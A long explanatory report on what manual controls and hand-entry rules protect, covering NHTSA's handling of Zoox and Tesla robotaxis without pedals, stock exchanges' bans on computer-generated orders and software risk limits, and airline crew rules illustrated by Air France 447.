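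NHTSA recognizes some of this. Its proposals mention driverless vehicles "equipped with controls for specialized use", and at a workshop in November 2025 it held a session on how automated vehicles and emergency crews interact. A technician who drives a broken robotaxi home in the rain also needs wipers, mirrors and a gear display as much as any other driver. This supports the agency's decision to keep every existing requirement for vehicles that still have manual controls.

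Companies can also meet these needs without built-in controls. Staff at a remote center can direct a stranded car to pull over if its computer and connection still work, and a tow truck can move it if they don't. At a depot, a technician can walk beside the car and move it with a handheld plug-in controller. Even when a robotaxi has a steering wheel, firefighters may be unable to use it because they don't know how to take the car out of automated mode.

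How much the controls help therefore depends on how often people use them, and solid public figures on that seem to be lacking. NHTSA says it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an automated driving system between mid-June and the end of 2025. Somebody probably had to move the car by hand after some of them, but the total does not show how many.

Evidence on passengers who interfere is equally limited. Waymo does not allow riders in the driver's seat, which should make accidental presses rare, but a drunk passenger could still climb over. Funk reported that Zoox has carried more than half a million people in vehicles without a wheel. Those riders could not have interfered in this way, so their trips don't show how many would have tried.

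A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis makes 5 million trips a year, and each car gets stranded in traffic once a year. If a technician can drive a stranded car away 30 minutes sooner than a tow truck could remove it, the controls prevent 500 hours of blocked road a year. If another vehicle hits a stranded car once in every 1,000 such hours, the controls prevent half a crash a year. Suppose also that a passenger causes a crash by grabbing the wheel or stepping on the brake once in 10 million trips. That adds half a crash a year, cancelling that benefit. Either crash rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Operators could narrow the range by reporting every manual takeover and how long it takes to clear stranded cars with and without controls.

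NHTSA's definition of manual controls may lead makers to move the controls outside the car or remove them before anyone has these figures. They may do so even where a simple control inside would be the quickest way to clear a blocked road. The definition covers controls that an occupant can use for sustained steering or speed control, with no exception for those that work only at walking pace. If a maker put a small joystick inside an otherwise driverless car for depot staff, the car could again need a brake pedal, wipers and a gear display. The same joystick on a cable, used by someone standing outside, would probably not count, because that person is not an occupant.

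## What happens when a car maker leaves the required controls out?

A company that wants to run a car in the US without a required control can ask NHTSA for an exemption, or it can certify that the car complies anyway and defend that claim if the agency challenges it. Amazon's Zoox has done both with the same robotaxi, while Tesla has so far only certified the Cybercab. An exemption limits the number of cars and sets conditions, some of which protect people better than an unused pedal would. A company that certifies its own car accepts neither the limit nor the conditions, so other companies have reason to watch how the Cybercab audit ends.

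### What an exemption requires

A car maker usually applies for a temporary exemption from specific requirements under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. Federal law allows more than one ground for an exemption, including that it would make it easier to develop a new safety feature or evaluate it on the road, according to the trade association MEMA (2026). NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption on another ground, that compliance would have prevented the company from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard (*Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, 2026). WardsAuto reported that an applicant must support such a claim with a detailed analysis, including test results.

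Under ordinary compliance, a car with excellent brakes and no wipers fails the wiper standard. An applicant for an exemption based on overall safety compares whole vehicles instead, so a strength in one part can apparently make up for a weakness in another. NHTSA can also ask whether something else now does the missing part's job. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a vehicle without a brake pedal stops within the same distance as a car with one.

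The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year limits the damage if the agency gets this comparison wrong. Suppose each exempted vehicle causes 0.002 more injuries a year than a compliant one (an invented figure), and nobody notices at first. A fleet of 5,000, the most Zoox may deploy in two years, would cause 10 extra injuries a year, while a fleet of a million would cause 2,000. But the cap also applies to vehicles that turn out to be safer than ordinary cars, and in that case it delays a benefit.

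### Zoox certifies a car without pedals

Zoox certified its robotaxi on June 30, 2022, and announced the certification in July. The vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, can travel in either direction, and seats four people face to face. Zoox labeled it as meeting the federal standards. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's closing summary of the case, calls the company "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicle itself instead of seeking an exemption.

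In September 2022 NHTSA sent Zoox a Special Order, a formal demand for answers under oath. The *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* warned that an incomplete or untruthful response could cost the company up to $24,423 a day, to a maximum of about $122 million. Many of the questions were about how the wording of a rule applied to the vehicle's design. Federal regulations define a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system", so NHTSA asked whether a vehicle without a steering wheel had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. It also asked how Zoox had decided which end of a two-way vehicle was the front, since many requirements depend on that.

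NHTSA also asked about wipers. The standard requires every vehicle to have a power-driven wiping system. Zoox had written on Twitter that its vehicle "isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue" with rain, but had classified it as a passenger car for certification. In December 2020, NHTSA had announced that a maker could not certify a vehicle that has no brake pedal, and Zoox had filed a public comment disagreeing.

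Zoox (2022) answered that where a standard could be read as requiring a particular piece of hardware, it had looked at the requirement's safety purpose, its origins and NHTSA's reasons for it. The company noted that federal law defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for *performance*. It also cited letters in which NHTSA had read its own rules flexibly. In 1999, for example, the agency let a maker certify a hybrid car with start/stop technology that broke the literal wording of the transmission standard, because the design still served the rule's purpose. NHTSA said it would update the wording later.

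The 1999 letter gives Zoox some support, because it shows that NHTSA will sometimes put a rule's purpose ahead of its wording when a required function works in a new way. But NHTSA had already told Google in 2016 that the agency could not remove the foot control requirement through interpretation, and it had repeated its view on the pedal since. Zoox therefore knew when it certified its vehicle that NHTSA read the brake standard differently.

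In testing its vehicle, the company used NHTSA's published procedures as written for 20 standards, made minor adjustments for four, and devised its own way of applying the controls for three. The agency accepts that a careful maker may certify a car on which it cannot run the exact test. Even so, in March 2023 NHTSA opened a formal investigation, called an audit query. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) records that the agency would examine how far the certification depended on procedures the company had developed itself, or on the company's decisions that some standards did not apply.

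### Inspectors with calipers and masking tape

In 2024 three NHTSA employees went to a Zoox building in Las Vegas with measuring tools. Their report that December listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. Among them were missing brake pedals, mirrors, wipers and defoggers. The agency did not publish the findings, but The Washington Post obtained the report from state officials. The Post's account ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025).

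Zoox replied that such equipment made sense for human drivers but not for its robotaxi, whose software does not use the view through the windshield. That is a reasonable answer for the mirrors and wipers, but the inspectors also found that the windshields were not made of the required type of glass, which could put people at risk in a crash. A passenger thrown against the glass needs the same protection whether software or a person is driving. Michael Brooks, who runs the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, called it "a big screwup" and asked what other problems only a crash test would reveal.

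It is unclear whether Zoox thought the glass requirement irrelevant or made a mistake, but the inspection found a problem that people debating pedals would have missed. A company has a conflict of interest when it decides which of the rules it must follow still matter.

Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, told the Post that the findings did not necessarily mean the robotaxi was inherently unsafe and had no bearing on how well its software handled traffic. He was more troubled by the states' response. California requires automated vehicles to meet the federal standards, and Wansley could not see how the state could let Zoox keep testing without a federal exemption. California's motor vehicle department said the federal review was still open and referred other questions to NHTSA and Zoox. Nevada's department had taken no action.

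### Permission for a demonstration

Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025 without conceding the argument. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, acknowledged that NHTSA read the standards differently, and said it was applying "in order to resolve this matter". It also expected to keep its existing robotaxis on the road while the agency considered the request.

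This exemption came under Section 30114(a) rather than Part 555. Section 30114(a) lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for particular purposes, including demonstrations. The agency had long used it for imports, including 347 vehicles with automated driving systems between 2016 and 2024. In April 2025 it opened the program to vehicles built in the US.

NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4, 2025, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with all applicable standards. It closed its investigation the same day. The investigation covered one vehicle when it opened and 64 when it closed. The closing summary mentions no penalty and no final decision on whether the original certification was lawful. The exemption did not cover certain 2023 models, but Zoox had already taken those off public roads.

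The permission letter from NHTSA (2025) contains 28 conditions. The agency did not present them as replacements for the missing controls, but several do similar jobs:

- A trained remote assistant must be attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop or pull over. This is partly a functional equivalent of a brake pedal, although an assistant far away may notice a hazard later than someone on board.
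- Staff must be available to go to any vehicle and move it out of the way, if necessary under manual control. In a converted robotaxi, a technician would use the steering wheel for this.
- The vehicles may not operate in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or icy conditions, or in winds above 25 miles per hour. An ordinary car relies on wipers and defoggers in some of this weather.
- The software or a remote assistant must be able to sound a horn that people can hear from at least 200 feet away.

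Each of these depends on people or equipment that must work, whereas a maker could satisfy the brake standard with a pedal in front of an empty seat. The remote assistant could also become a human safeguard in name only if one person had to watch too many vehicles. NHTSA requires Zoox to train its assistants and regularly monitor their performance, which should make this less likely.

Zoox also has to report crashes and injuries within one business day. It must notify NHTSA whenever a vehicle sits in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and cannot continue without outside help, or when staff have to recover it from a lane. Every month it reports each vehicle's mileage, sudden braking, and lost connections lasting longer than 15 seconds. NHTSA can use the stranding and mileage reports to calculate how often a robotaxi blocks the road per mile driven, which would help to show how useful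 built-in controls are.

### Permission to charge for rides

The demonstration exemption did not let Zoox keep any fares. To run a commercial service, it applied for a new exemption under Part 555, which NHTSA granted in July 2026. The new exemption covers parts of eight standards: defrosting, wipers, lighting, rear visibility, brakes, glazing (the windows), and two kinds of occupant protection. The public file includes a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders, who may have to deal with a vehicle that has no controls they recognize.

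| | Demonstration exemption (August 2025) | Commercial exemption (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Zoox may not earn revenue from them | Zoox may charge |
| Vehicles | Only those listed, at most 50 running at first | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Term | One year | Two years |
| Where | Named areas of California and Nevada | Zoox must publish a map of where it operates |
| Oversight | 28 conditions, with monthly reports | Extra reporting, and authorizations that NHTSA can update |

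Zoox is still not allowed to sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicles' systems exceed the performance the standards would require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the software would operate appropriately, according to Carrier Management (2026). To do that, NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it may expand as the technology matures. According to Carscoops (2026), the agency can withdraw the exemption if it finds a serious safety problem, and all remote operators must be in the US.

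### No federal standard for the driving itself

In the July 2026 grant, NHTSA acknowledged that its review was limited. It wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for software that takes over driving from a person, as Axios quotes it, and added that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety performance when deciding on an exemption.

This is because NHTSA decides on an exemption by comparing the unusual vehicle with one that meets every standard. Those standards cover hardware such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and leave the driver's skill to the states. So when software replaces the driver, NHTSA still compares the two vehicles' hardware.

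Suppose two robotaxis traveling at 50 km/h can both stop within 12 meters once their software sends the braking command, but one recognizes a pedestrian a second later than the other. That car travels another 14 meters before it begins to brake, and may hit her. Both cars would do equally well in a test of stopping distance, and adding a brake pedal that nobody presses would not help either one stop sooner.

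How closely the federal government supervises automated driving therefore depends partly on whether the vehicle has the required controls. A company can put its software in a converted car with an unused wheel and pedals, and the federal exemption rules will not cap its fleet or require Operational Authorizations. The same software in a vehicle without pedals needs an exemption, and NHTSA then places conditions on how the company operates it. NHTSA collects crash reports on both kinds of vehicle and can order recalls of either, and states can require permits. But the presence of pedals is a poor basis for setting the level of federal supervision, because it has nothing to do with how well the software drives.

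Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Axios that NHTSA's statement makes self-certification easier for Tesla, whose driving system relies on cameras alone and has drawn heavy scrutiny. Cathy Chase, who heads a safety advocacy group, objected that there was no evidence yet that automated vehicles are safe, and that the government seemed to be favoring mass deployment. Both can be right. If the standards do not cover how well software drives, a company can accurately certify a car that has not been shown to drive safely.

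NHTSA is working with a consortium run by an affiliate of the engineering society SAE on the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. Quartz (2026) reported that the project will take three years and cost $5 million, so it should finish around mid-2029. The agency would probably still have to turn the results into a rule to make them binding.

### The Cybercab

Tesla began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, using a small number of the estimated 1,000 Cybercabs it had built. It told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercabs as compliant and planned to add more vehicles and cities. The agency opened its investigation, Audit Query AQ26002, the day service began. It had opened its audit of Zoox eight months after that company's certification.

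A week later, on September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests. Lambert reported that $139 million was at stake, presumably the same maximum penalty that Zoox had faced, adjusted for inflation. Some of the questions closely follow those in the Zoox order. NHTSA asked Tesla to identify the requirements it had decided did not apply to the Cybercab and fully justify each decision. It asked how the car could satisfy the rule requiring a foot control for the brakes, and how it could comply without an exemption. It also asked for any evidence that the cars fail a standard, even from tests that Tesla considered invalid.

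NHTSA had described the Cybercab in its opening document as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. According to Carscoops, the agency also asked in its order whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, whether Tesla relied on such controls or other driver equipment when it certified the car, and, if so, how removing them could be lawful, given the federal ban on making required safety equipment inoperative.

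No public evidence shows that Tesla certified the Cybercab this way, and the order does not establish that it did. If it had, it would have trouble defending the removal. Suppose a maker attaches a brake pedal, certifies the car, and removes the pedal before the first passenger gets in. The maker has disabled required equipment if the standard requires the pedal, and otherwise it didn't need the pedal to certify the car. A pedal present only for certification would also protect passengers even less than an idle one that stays in the car, because nobody could use it in an emergency.

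Temporary controls can also have an innocent use. A test driver may need a way to bring a car up to speed on a track, and a plug-in controller would be enough. The controller would be test equipment, like the calipers the inspectors took to Las Vegas, and the car would still have everything a standard requires after it was removed. The answer to NHTSA's question therefore depends on whether there were any temporary controls and, if so, what they were for.

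Tesla had until September 30 to answer. Rivers reported that it asked for eight more weeks and that NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla's public filing only claims confidentiality for the whole answer, so a rival with a similar design cannot tell whether Tesla's reasoning would also cover its own car. Zoox also asked the agency to keep material confidential, but the public version of its 2022 answer still sets out its legal argument. No outcome of the Tesla audit appears to be public as of early December 2026.

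### What a maker gains by waiting

Zoox's investigation lasted 29 months. If the Cybercab's took as long, it would end in February 2029, and NHTSA may well have changed the brake and mirror rules by then. Axios called Tesla's approach a game of chicken, in which the company bets that its reading of the rules will hold up or that the rules will change before the dispute has consequences. On an earnings call before the launch, Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, called NHTSA "a partner" but didn't go so far as to say the two were in lockstep.

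New rules might not make cars already on the road compliant, because a car normally has to meet the standards in force when it was built, but an exemption might. On the day it announced Zoox's exemption, NHTSA published a rule updating how exemptions apply to vehicles built before the exemption takes effect, according to Quartz. Depending on the details, that rule could help a maker that builds cars before applying for an exemption.

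Other companies can draw mixed lessons from the Zoox case. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, described Zoox's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". The investigation ended with an exemption and no announced penalty, and Zoox kept running vehicles that federal inspectors had found apparently noncompliant. But it received permission for commercial service only in July 2026, four years after it certified the first vehicle, and with a cap it had hoped to avoid.

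Tesla has more to lose than Zoox did because it has built far more cars. If NHTSA found that the Cybercab needs a brake pedal, it could seek a recall, and adding a pedal to a car designed without one might cost so much that Tesla would take the cars off the road instead. A large fleet may also make NHTSA more reluctant to act, because it would have to explain to passengers why their rides had stopped over a pedal it has proposed to make optional. A maker that expects this reluctance has a reason to build as many cars as it can before the agency decides.

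## What happened when stock exchanges required orders to be typed by hand?

When stock exchanges required people to type orders by hand, traders with computers found ways to supply the keystrokes, and the exchanges eventually dropped the requirement. One trader built a machine to press the keys. Others had a computer prepare each order and a person press a single key to release it. Three US options exchanges repealed their bans on computer-generated orders between 2003 and 2005. Markets now rely on limits built into software, which react faster than a person but catch only the errors someone programmed them to catch.

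### A machine with rubber fingers

In 1987, Thomas Peterffy, who later founded the brokerage firm Interactive Brokers, was trading on Nasdaq. The market had no trading floor, and traders typed their orders into a terminal. Peterffy did not want to type, so his engineers wired the terminal to their own computer, which decided what to trade and sent the orders itself, as Kestenbaum reported in *'We Built A Robot That Types'*.

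The firm traded so much that a senior Nasdaq official visited to see how it managed, and found a single terminal attached to a computer. He later called to say that the rules did not allow cutting wires and that all orders had to be entered through the keyboard. The firm had a week to fix the problem, so its engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the computer's orders. According to NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down*, the machine satisfied Nasdaq's rules.

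The story comes from Peterffy himself, and no independent account of the visit seems to be public. Neither version names the official or quotes the rule. The rubber fingers fully served the rule's purpose if Nasdaq mainly wanted to stop traders from tampering with its terminals, but not at all if it wanted a person to look at each order before it went out.

Every order still passed through the keyboard, so it affected trading in a way that an unused brake pedal doesn't affect driving. Suppose a person needs five seconds to type an order, the machine needs one second, and a direct connection needs a thousandth of a second. The machine would be faster than the person, but the keyboard would still limit how many orders the firm could send.

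### Nasdaq's rule on automated quotes

A written rule from the 1990s may show what worried Nasdaq. It applied to market makers, dealers who continually post quotes, meaning a price at which they will buy a stock and a higher one at which they will sell it. The rule covered quotes, not orders, so it may not be the one the official had in mind.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned Nasdaq, barred market makers from using software that, "without any cognizable human intervention", followed the best price in the market and kept their own quotes slightly worse. A dealer might use such software to meet its duty to post prices while avoiding trades. Every change in the best price could set off a burst of new quotes that gave nobody a better deal. NASD's *SEC Approves Changes To Third Market Trading Rules* (1998) attributes the ban to the strain these systems put on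 Nasdaq's computers.

The rule made an exception for updates that required "a physical, cognizable entry", such as typing into the firm's own system, which could then forward the quote automatically. This limited the number of messages because people type slowly. But a quote typed by hand isn't necessarily a good one, so for some stocks the NASD began to allow fully automated quotes that matched or improved on the best price, while still banning those that were worse.

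Nasdaq dropped the restrictions for its own stocks in 2005 because the capacity problems behind them no longer existed, according to a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2005), which regulates US securities markets. Firms had to file an application before they automated their quotes, but Nasdaq had never found reason to reject one or attach conditions. It had learned more by talking to the firms' programmers and traders, so the application served almost no purpose.

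Nasdaq kept one safeguard and broadened it. It could temporarily restrict any participant's automated orders or quotes to protect its systems, for example if a firm's software malfunctioned or message traffic surged. This power deals with overload directly, so it works equally well whether the messages come from a person, a program or a machine that presses keys.

### Why options exchanges wanted customers to type

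An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price by a set date, so its value changes when the stock's price moves. A market maker's quotes are then out of date until she updates them. On the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE), a system called RAES automatically filled small customer orders at the quoted price and assigned a market maker to take the other side.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market maker is offering an option at $2.00 a share when the stock jumps, making the option worth $2.10. She needs three seconds to update her quote. A customer who takes five seconds to type an order is too late, but one whose computer reacts in a tenth of a second can buy 50 contracts, each covering 100 shares, and gain $500 at the market maker's expense.

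In September 2000 the SEC approved CBOE Rule 6.8A, which barred members from sending orders through the exchange's electronic routing system if a computer had created and sent them "without manual input" and RAES could fill them. A person had to type the order's terms into a screen, for example, or select a displayed order to trade against.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000) explains that the typing requirement was meant to help market makers "compete more effectively" with customers who had electronic systems. The exchange did not present the requirement as a way to catch mistakes. The exchange said it relied on market makers for competition and liquidity (how easily investors can buy and sell), and the SEC accepted that customers with automated systems could otherwise gain a significant advantage.

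The details of the rule fit this purpose. Computers could still send orders that improved on the exchange's best price. A rule meant to put a human check on software would presumably have covered those orders too, since a faulty program could send them as easily as any others. The International Securities Exchange (ISE) had a similar ban, so many customers had to type their orders into the first fully automated options exchange in the US. The Pacific Exchange went further. Its Rule 6.88, which the SEC's *regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* reproduces, banned computer-generated orders on a trading system that included software to update quotes automatically.

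Traders in Chicago's futures pits protected themselves more openly. According to *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015), the members of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange approved an electronic trading system in 1987 only on the condition that it would never trade the same products as the pits while the pits were open.

### How many keystrokes are enough?

The phrase "manual input" gave traders an easy way around the ban. Before the CBOE rule was approved, the trading firm Susquehanna, which supported it, warned that professionals would have a person press one key to send a computer's order and then call the order manual. In November 2000 the CBOE reported, in a filing that the SEC published, that traders had already done this on other exchanges. In the example above, pressing one key might take half a second, so the trader would still reach the old quote well before the market maker could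 change it.

The CBOE proposed to treat an order as electronic even if a person had played a "minimal" part in sending it. The exchange did not want to set a minimum number of keystrokes, because traders who knew that one was too few would use two, or touch a screen. It asked for leeway to decide what counted as minimal and offered to advise its members.

Interactive Brokers, Peterffy's company, objected. By then, automated typing no longer required mechanical fingers. The company's general counsel, Battan (2001), wrote to the SEC that a program could imitate a person typing, with random pauses of less than a second between keystrokes, and that brokers would be unable to detect it.

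Battan also questioned whether a keystroke shows that a trader has used judgment. One trader might press a key without thinking to send whatever order the computer had produced, while another might study each order before deciding whether to send or delete it. Both press a single key, but only the second is likely to catch a bad order. A trader who unthinkingly retyped the computer's whole order would press many more keys and add no more judgment than the first.

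Both sides had money at stake. Battan's company served customers who traded by computer, and by his account one of the exchange's market makers had asked for the stricter wording. Even so, his objection to counting keystrokes is sound. The CBOE's amendment may never have taken effect. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005) records the repeal of Rule 6.8A and gives the rule's full text, which does not mention minimal intervention.

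### What a typing machine leaves intact

Typing orders by hand can serve several purposes, and a rule that requires it may rely on only one of them. The table compares a person who types each order with two easier ways of meeting a typing requirement.

| Purpose of hand entry | A person types each order | A person presses one key | A machine types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a mistaken order | Sometimes | Only if the person reads it | No |
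| Limit the number of messages | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Give dealers time to update quotes | Yes, if typing takes longer than updating | Rarely | Rarely |
| Protect the exchange's terminal from tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Typing orders by hand is a poor way to provide a human check, which is the purpose most people would probably think of. Interactive Brokers argued in 2003 that bans on automated orders led traders to insert manual steps that made errors more likely, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2003). Suppose a program produces one mistaken order in 100,000, and a typist catches half of these but mistypes one order in 1,000. Over a million orders, the typist would add about 1,000 mistakes while preventing 5.

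That count weights all mistakes equally, which makes the program look better than it is. The typist's errors happen separately, and she may notice and correct one. A faulty program can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. A typist who enters the program's orders limits this repetition even if she notices nothing, because she types slowly.

A typing machine is still slower than a direct connection, so it keeps some of the protection that typing by hand provides. But the speed limit applies to each keyboard rather than to each trader, so if Nasdaq had let Peterffy use ten terminals, he could have built ten machines.

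### Why the exchanges dropped their bans

The Philadelphia Stock Exchange adopted its ban in September 2000 and asked to repeal it less than three years later. In a letter to the SEC, it called the repeal a competitive initiative. Rival exchanges were becoming more automated, and the exchange wanted the business of customers who traded by computer. It added that its improved systems had narrowed any advantage these customers had over its dealers.

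Susquehanna opposed the repeal, arguing that automated traders would instantly exploit every error or delay in a dealer's quotes, and that dealers would respond by offering to trade smaller amounts. This is a better argument for hand entry than protecting dealers' profits, because ordinary investors also lose if dealers become less willing to trade. Interactive Brokers replied that the ban protected dealers who had not invested in adequate systems, and that repeal would make them update their prices faster. The SEC approved the repeal in October 2003, expecting faster trading and a smaller gap between buying and selling prices.

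The CBOE followed in January 2005, explaining that its market makers could now manage their exposure more quickly and no longer needed the rule. If the market maker in the earlier example has software that updates her quote in a twentieth of a second, she can change it before a computer that needs a tenth of a second can trade on it, so it no longer matters to her whether customers type their orders.

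The ISE gave a different reason for its ban. It told the SEC in 2004 that one purpose was to stop firms from acting like market makers without accepting a market maker's duties. A firm could do this with software that rapidly placed and canceled orders, much as a dealer posts and changes quotes. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval to a Proposed Rule Change* (2004) let the exchange lift the ban for orders that cannot wait in the order book, such as those that must trade immediately or be canceled. These orders are well suited to trading against outdated quotes, so the ISE had apparently stopped relying on the ban to protect its dealers from faster customers. In March 2005, the ISE proposed dropping the rest of the ban and noted that the Chicago and Philadelphia exchanges had already done so, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing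 and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005).

Philadelphia and Chicago kept a more direct limit on speed. In Philadelphia, a customer could not send more than one order in the same option issue through the automatic system within 15 seconds. The exchange counted all accounts with the same owner together, so a trader could not get around the limit by opening more accounts. A typing machine gives no advantage under such a rule. The limit gives the dealer time to react before the next order, although the first can still hit an outdated quote at full speed.

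Peterffy and Battan (2002), in *Why Haven't Dealers and Exchanges More Fully Automated the Handling and Execution*, criticized both kinds of rule. They argued that dealers in manual markets profited from seeing orders before others did and from having time, sometimes up to 90 seconds, to decide whether to trade. They accepted that dealers who had to keep markets stable deserved something in return, but wanted exchanges to pay them openly, for example by charging traders who accept a quote and rewarding those who post one. Investors could then see what they were paying, which they cannot do when dealers are compensated through delays.

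Peterffy later favored rules that slow trading down. He told Kestenbaum that saving three milliseconds on an order "has absolutely no social value". This is compatible with his objection to hand entry, because a speed limit can apply to everyone, while the options exchanges made customers type and let dealers use software.

### Limits built into software

If nobody looks at an order before it goes out, someone has to decide in advance which orders to reject. Software can apply those decisions through pre-trade limits, which are checks made before an order reaches the market. A check might compare the order's price with recent prices, its size with a maximum, or the firm's total trading with what the firm can afford to lose, and reject anything over the limit. The rules of the ISE, now part of Nasdaq, include automated protections such as an "Order Price Protection" and a "Market Wide Risk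 Protection". Nasdaq ISE (2025) proposed to revise both.

The exchange also offers its members a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel its quotes or orders and block new ones. Using it is optional, as Nikolova reported in *Nasdaq ISE plans to expand Kill Switch risk protection*. The switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in just 45 minutes. The firm attributed the loss to its own programming error, which made its computers execute millions of unintended orders in nearly 150 stocks (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*).

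The average loss was about $163,000 a second. At that rate, a team that took ten minutes to find the cause and stop the program would have lost $98 million. An automatic limit that halted all trading after a loss of $5 million would have acted in about 31 seconds, if it measured losses accurately as they occurred.

A limit on individual orders might not have helped, because an order can have a normal price and size and still be one of a million that nobody intended. To catch this kind of error, software has to add up a firm's orders, holdings and losses across all stocks and be able to stop the trading program when a total is too high. If the software only sends a warning, someone still has to decide whether to stop the program, and that person may not be available.

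Slow typing would have contained the error. At five seconds an order, one person can type 540 orders in 45 minutes, and the rubber-fingered machine in the earlier example could type 2,700. Either total is a tiny fraction of the number Knight sent, although a few very large orders could still have done great damage. This may be the best safety argument for requiring a keyboard, but the options exchanges gave a different reason for their bans. A cap on orders per minute would limit errors in the same way without requiring a keyboard, and could leave ordinary trading fast and cheap.

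### Testing, and stopping too many programs at once

Even with good limits in place, software still needs to be tested before it trades with real money. Knight appears to have timed its faulty update for the launch of a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Exchange officials told Gandel that several firms, including Knight, had successfully tested the new system earlier that year, and Knight's rivals do not seem to have had similar trouble on launch day. Passing that test evidently did not mean that the software Knight later switched on was safe.

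James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, said that exchanges typically introduce a new trading platform with a few test stocks. The New York exchange made its program available for all stocks at once, though officials said they had told firms to start with only a few. A trading firm can also try its own updates on a few stocks first. If Knight's losses were spread evenly over 150 stocks, confining the faulty software to five would have limited them to about $15 million.

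In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that the SEC strengthen the procedures firms follow before they start using new trading software. By August 2012 the SEC had still not updated its policies, which dated from the aftermath of the 1987 stock market crash.

Automatic limits can also cause harm if many firms reach them together. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in five minutes. Violent price movements triggered the risk limits in many trading programs, and human supervisors switched off others, as MacKenzie describes. The programs tried to sell whatever shares they held, canceled their orders and stopped trading. So few offers to buy were left that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell almost instantly from around $40.50 to one cent. Overall prices had almost entirely recovered by 3 p.m., about 20 minutes after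 the plunge began. Each limit may have protected the firm that set it, but anyone who had to sell then needed some of those firms to keep buying.

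## What do cockpit controls and crew rules protect when the aircraft flies itself?

When an airliner flies on autopilot, its cockpit controls protect passengers only if someone who can reach them notices trouble and still knows how to fly. Crew rules put pilots in the seats but can't guarantee their attention or skill. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board, so rules about what its cockpit must contain or what its pilot must see help only if regulators adapt them to wherever the pilot is.

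### What the crew does while the autopilot flies

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and any other commercial airplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The "pilot flying" manages the aircraft's path, mostly by setting the autopilot. The "pilot monitoring" checks the autopilot settings and usually handles the radio.

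*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines, task by task, whether one pilot could do this work alone. The European study describes what can interrupt a quiet cruise. If the airspeed drifts from its target, the autopilot has disconnected, has a wrong setting or is malfunctioning, and a pilot must respond immediately. Pilots usually have more time to respond to an unexpected change of heading. They also steer around thunderstorms and suddenly closed airspace, and decide whether a passenger's illness justifies an early landing.

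The two pilots also watch each other. One simulation study suggested that a pilot takes 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague has become incapacitated. The signs include closing eyes, sweating, a change in skin color and inputs that make no sense. The pilot can check by asking the colleague a question.

The rules already allow for one pilot sometimes being unable to fly. Under EASA's guidance, a tired pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes, and the other pilot should wait another 20 minutes before handing over control. For about an hour, one of the two required pilots may be asleep or groggy. He is still more than a human present in name only, because the other pilot can wake him.

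### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at a cruising altitude of 35,000 feet when its airspeed readings became inconsistent. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with less automatic protection against a pilot's mistakes. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots were at the controls.

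France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, set out the causes in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Besides the airspeed failure, they included "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had taken the jet outside its safe flight limits. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots did not recognize the stall or recover from it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

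According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft fell from its cruising altitude into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew members.

The two copilots had the controls within reach, but they didn't recognize the problem or act correctly. Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and neither had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or to fly with doubtful airspeed readings.

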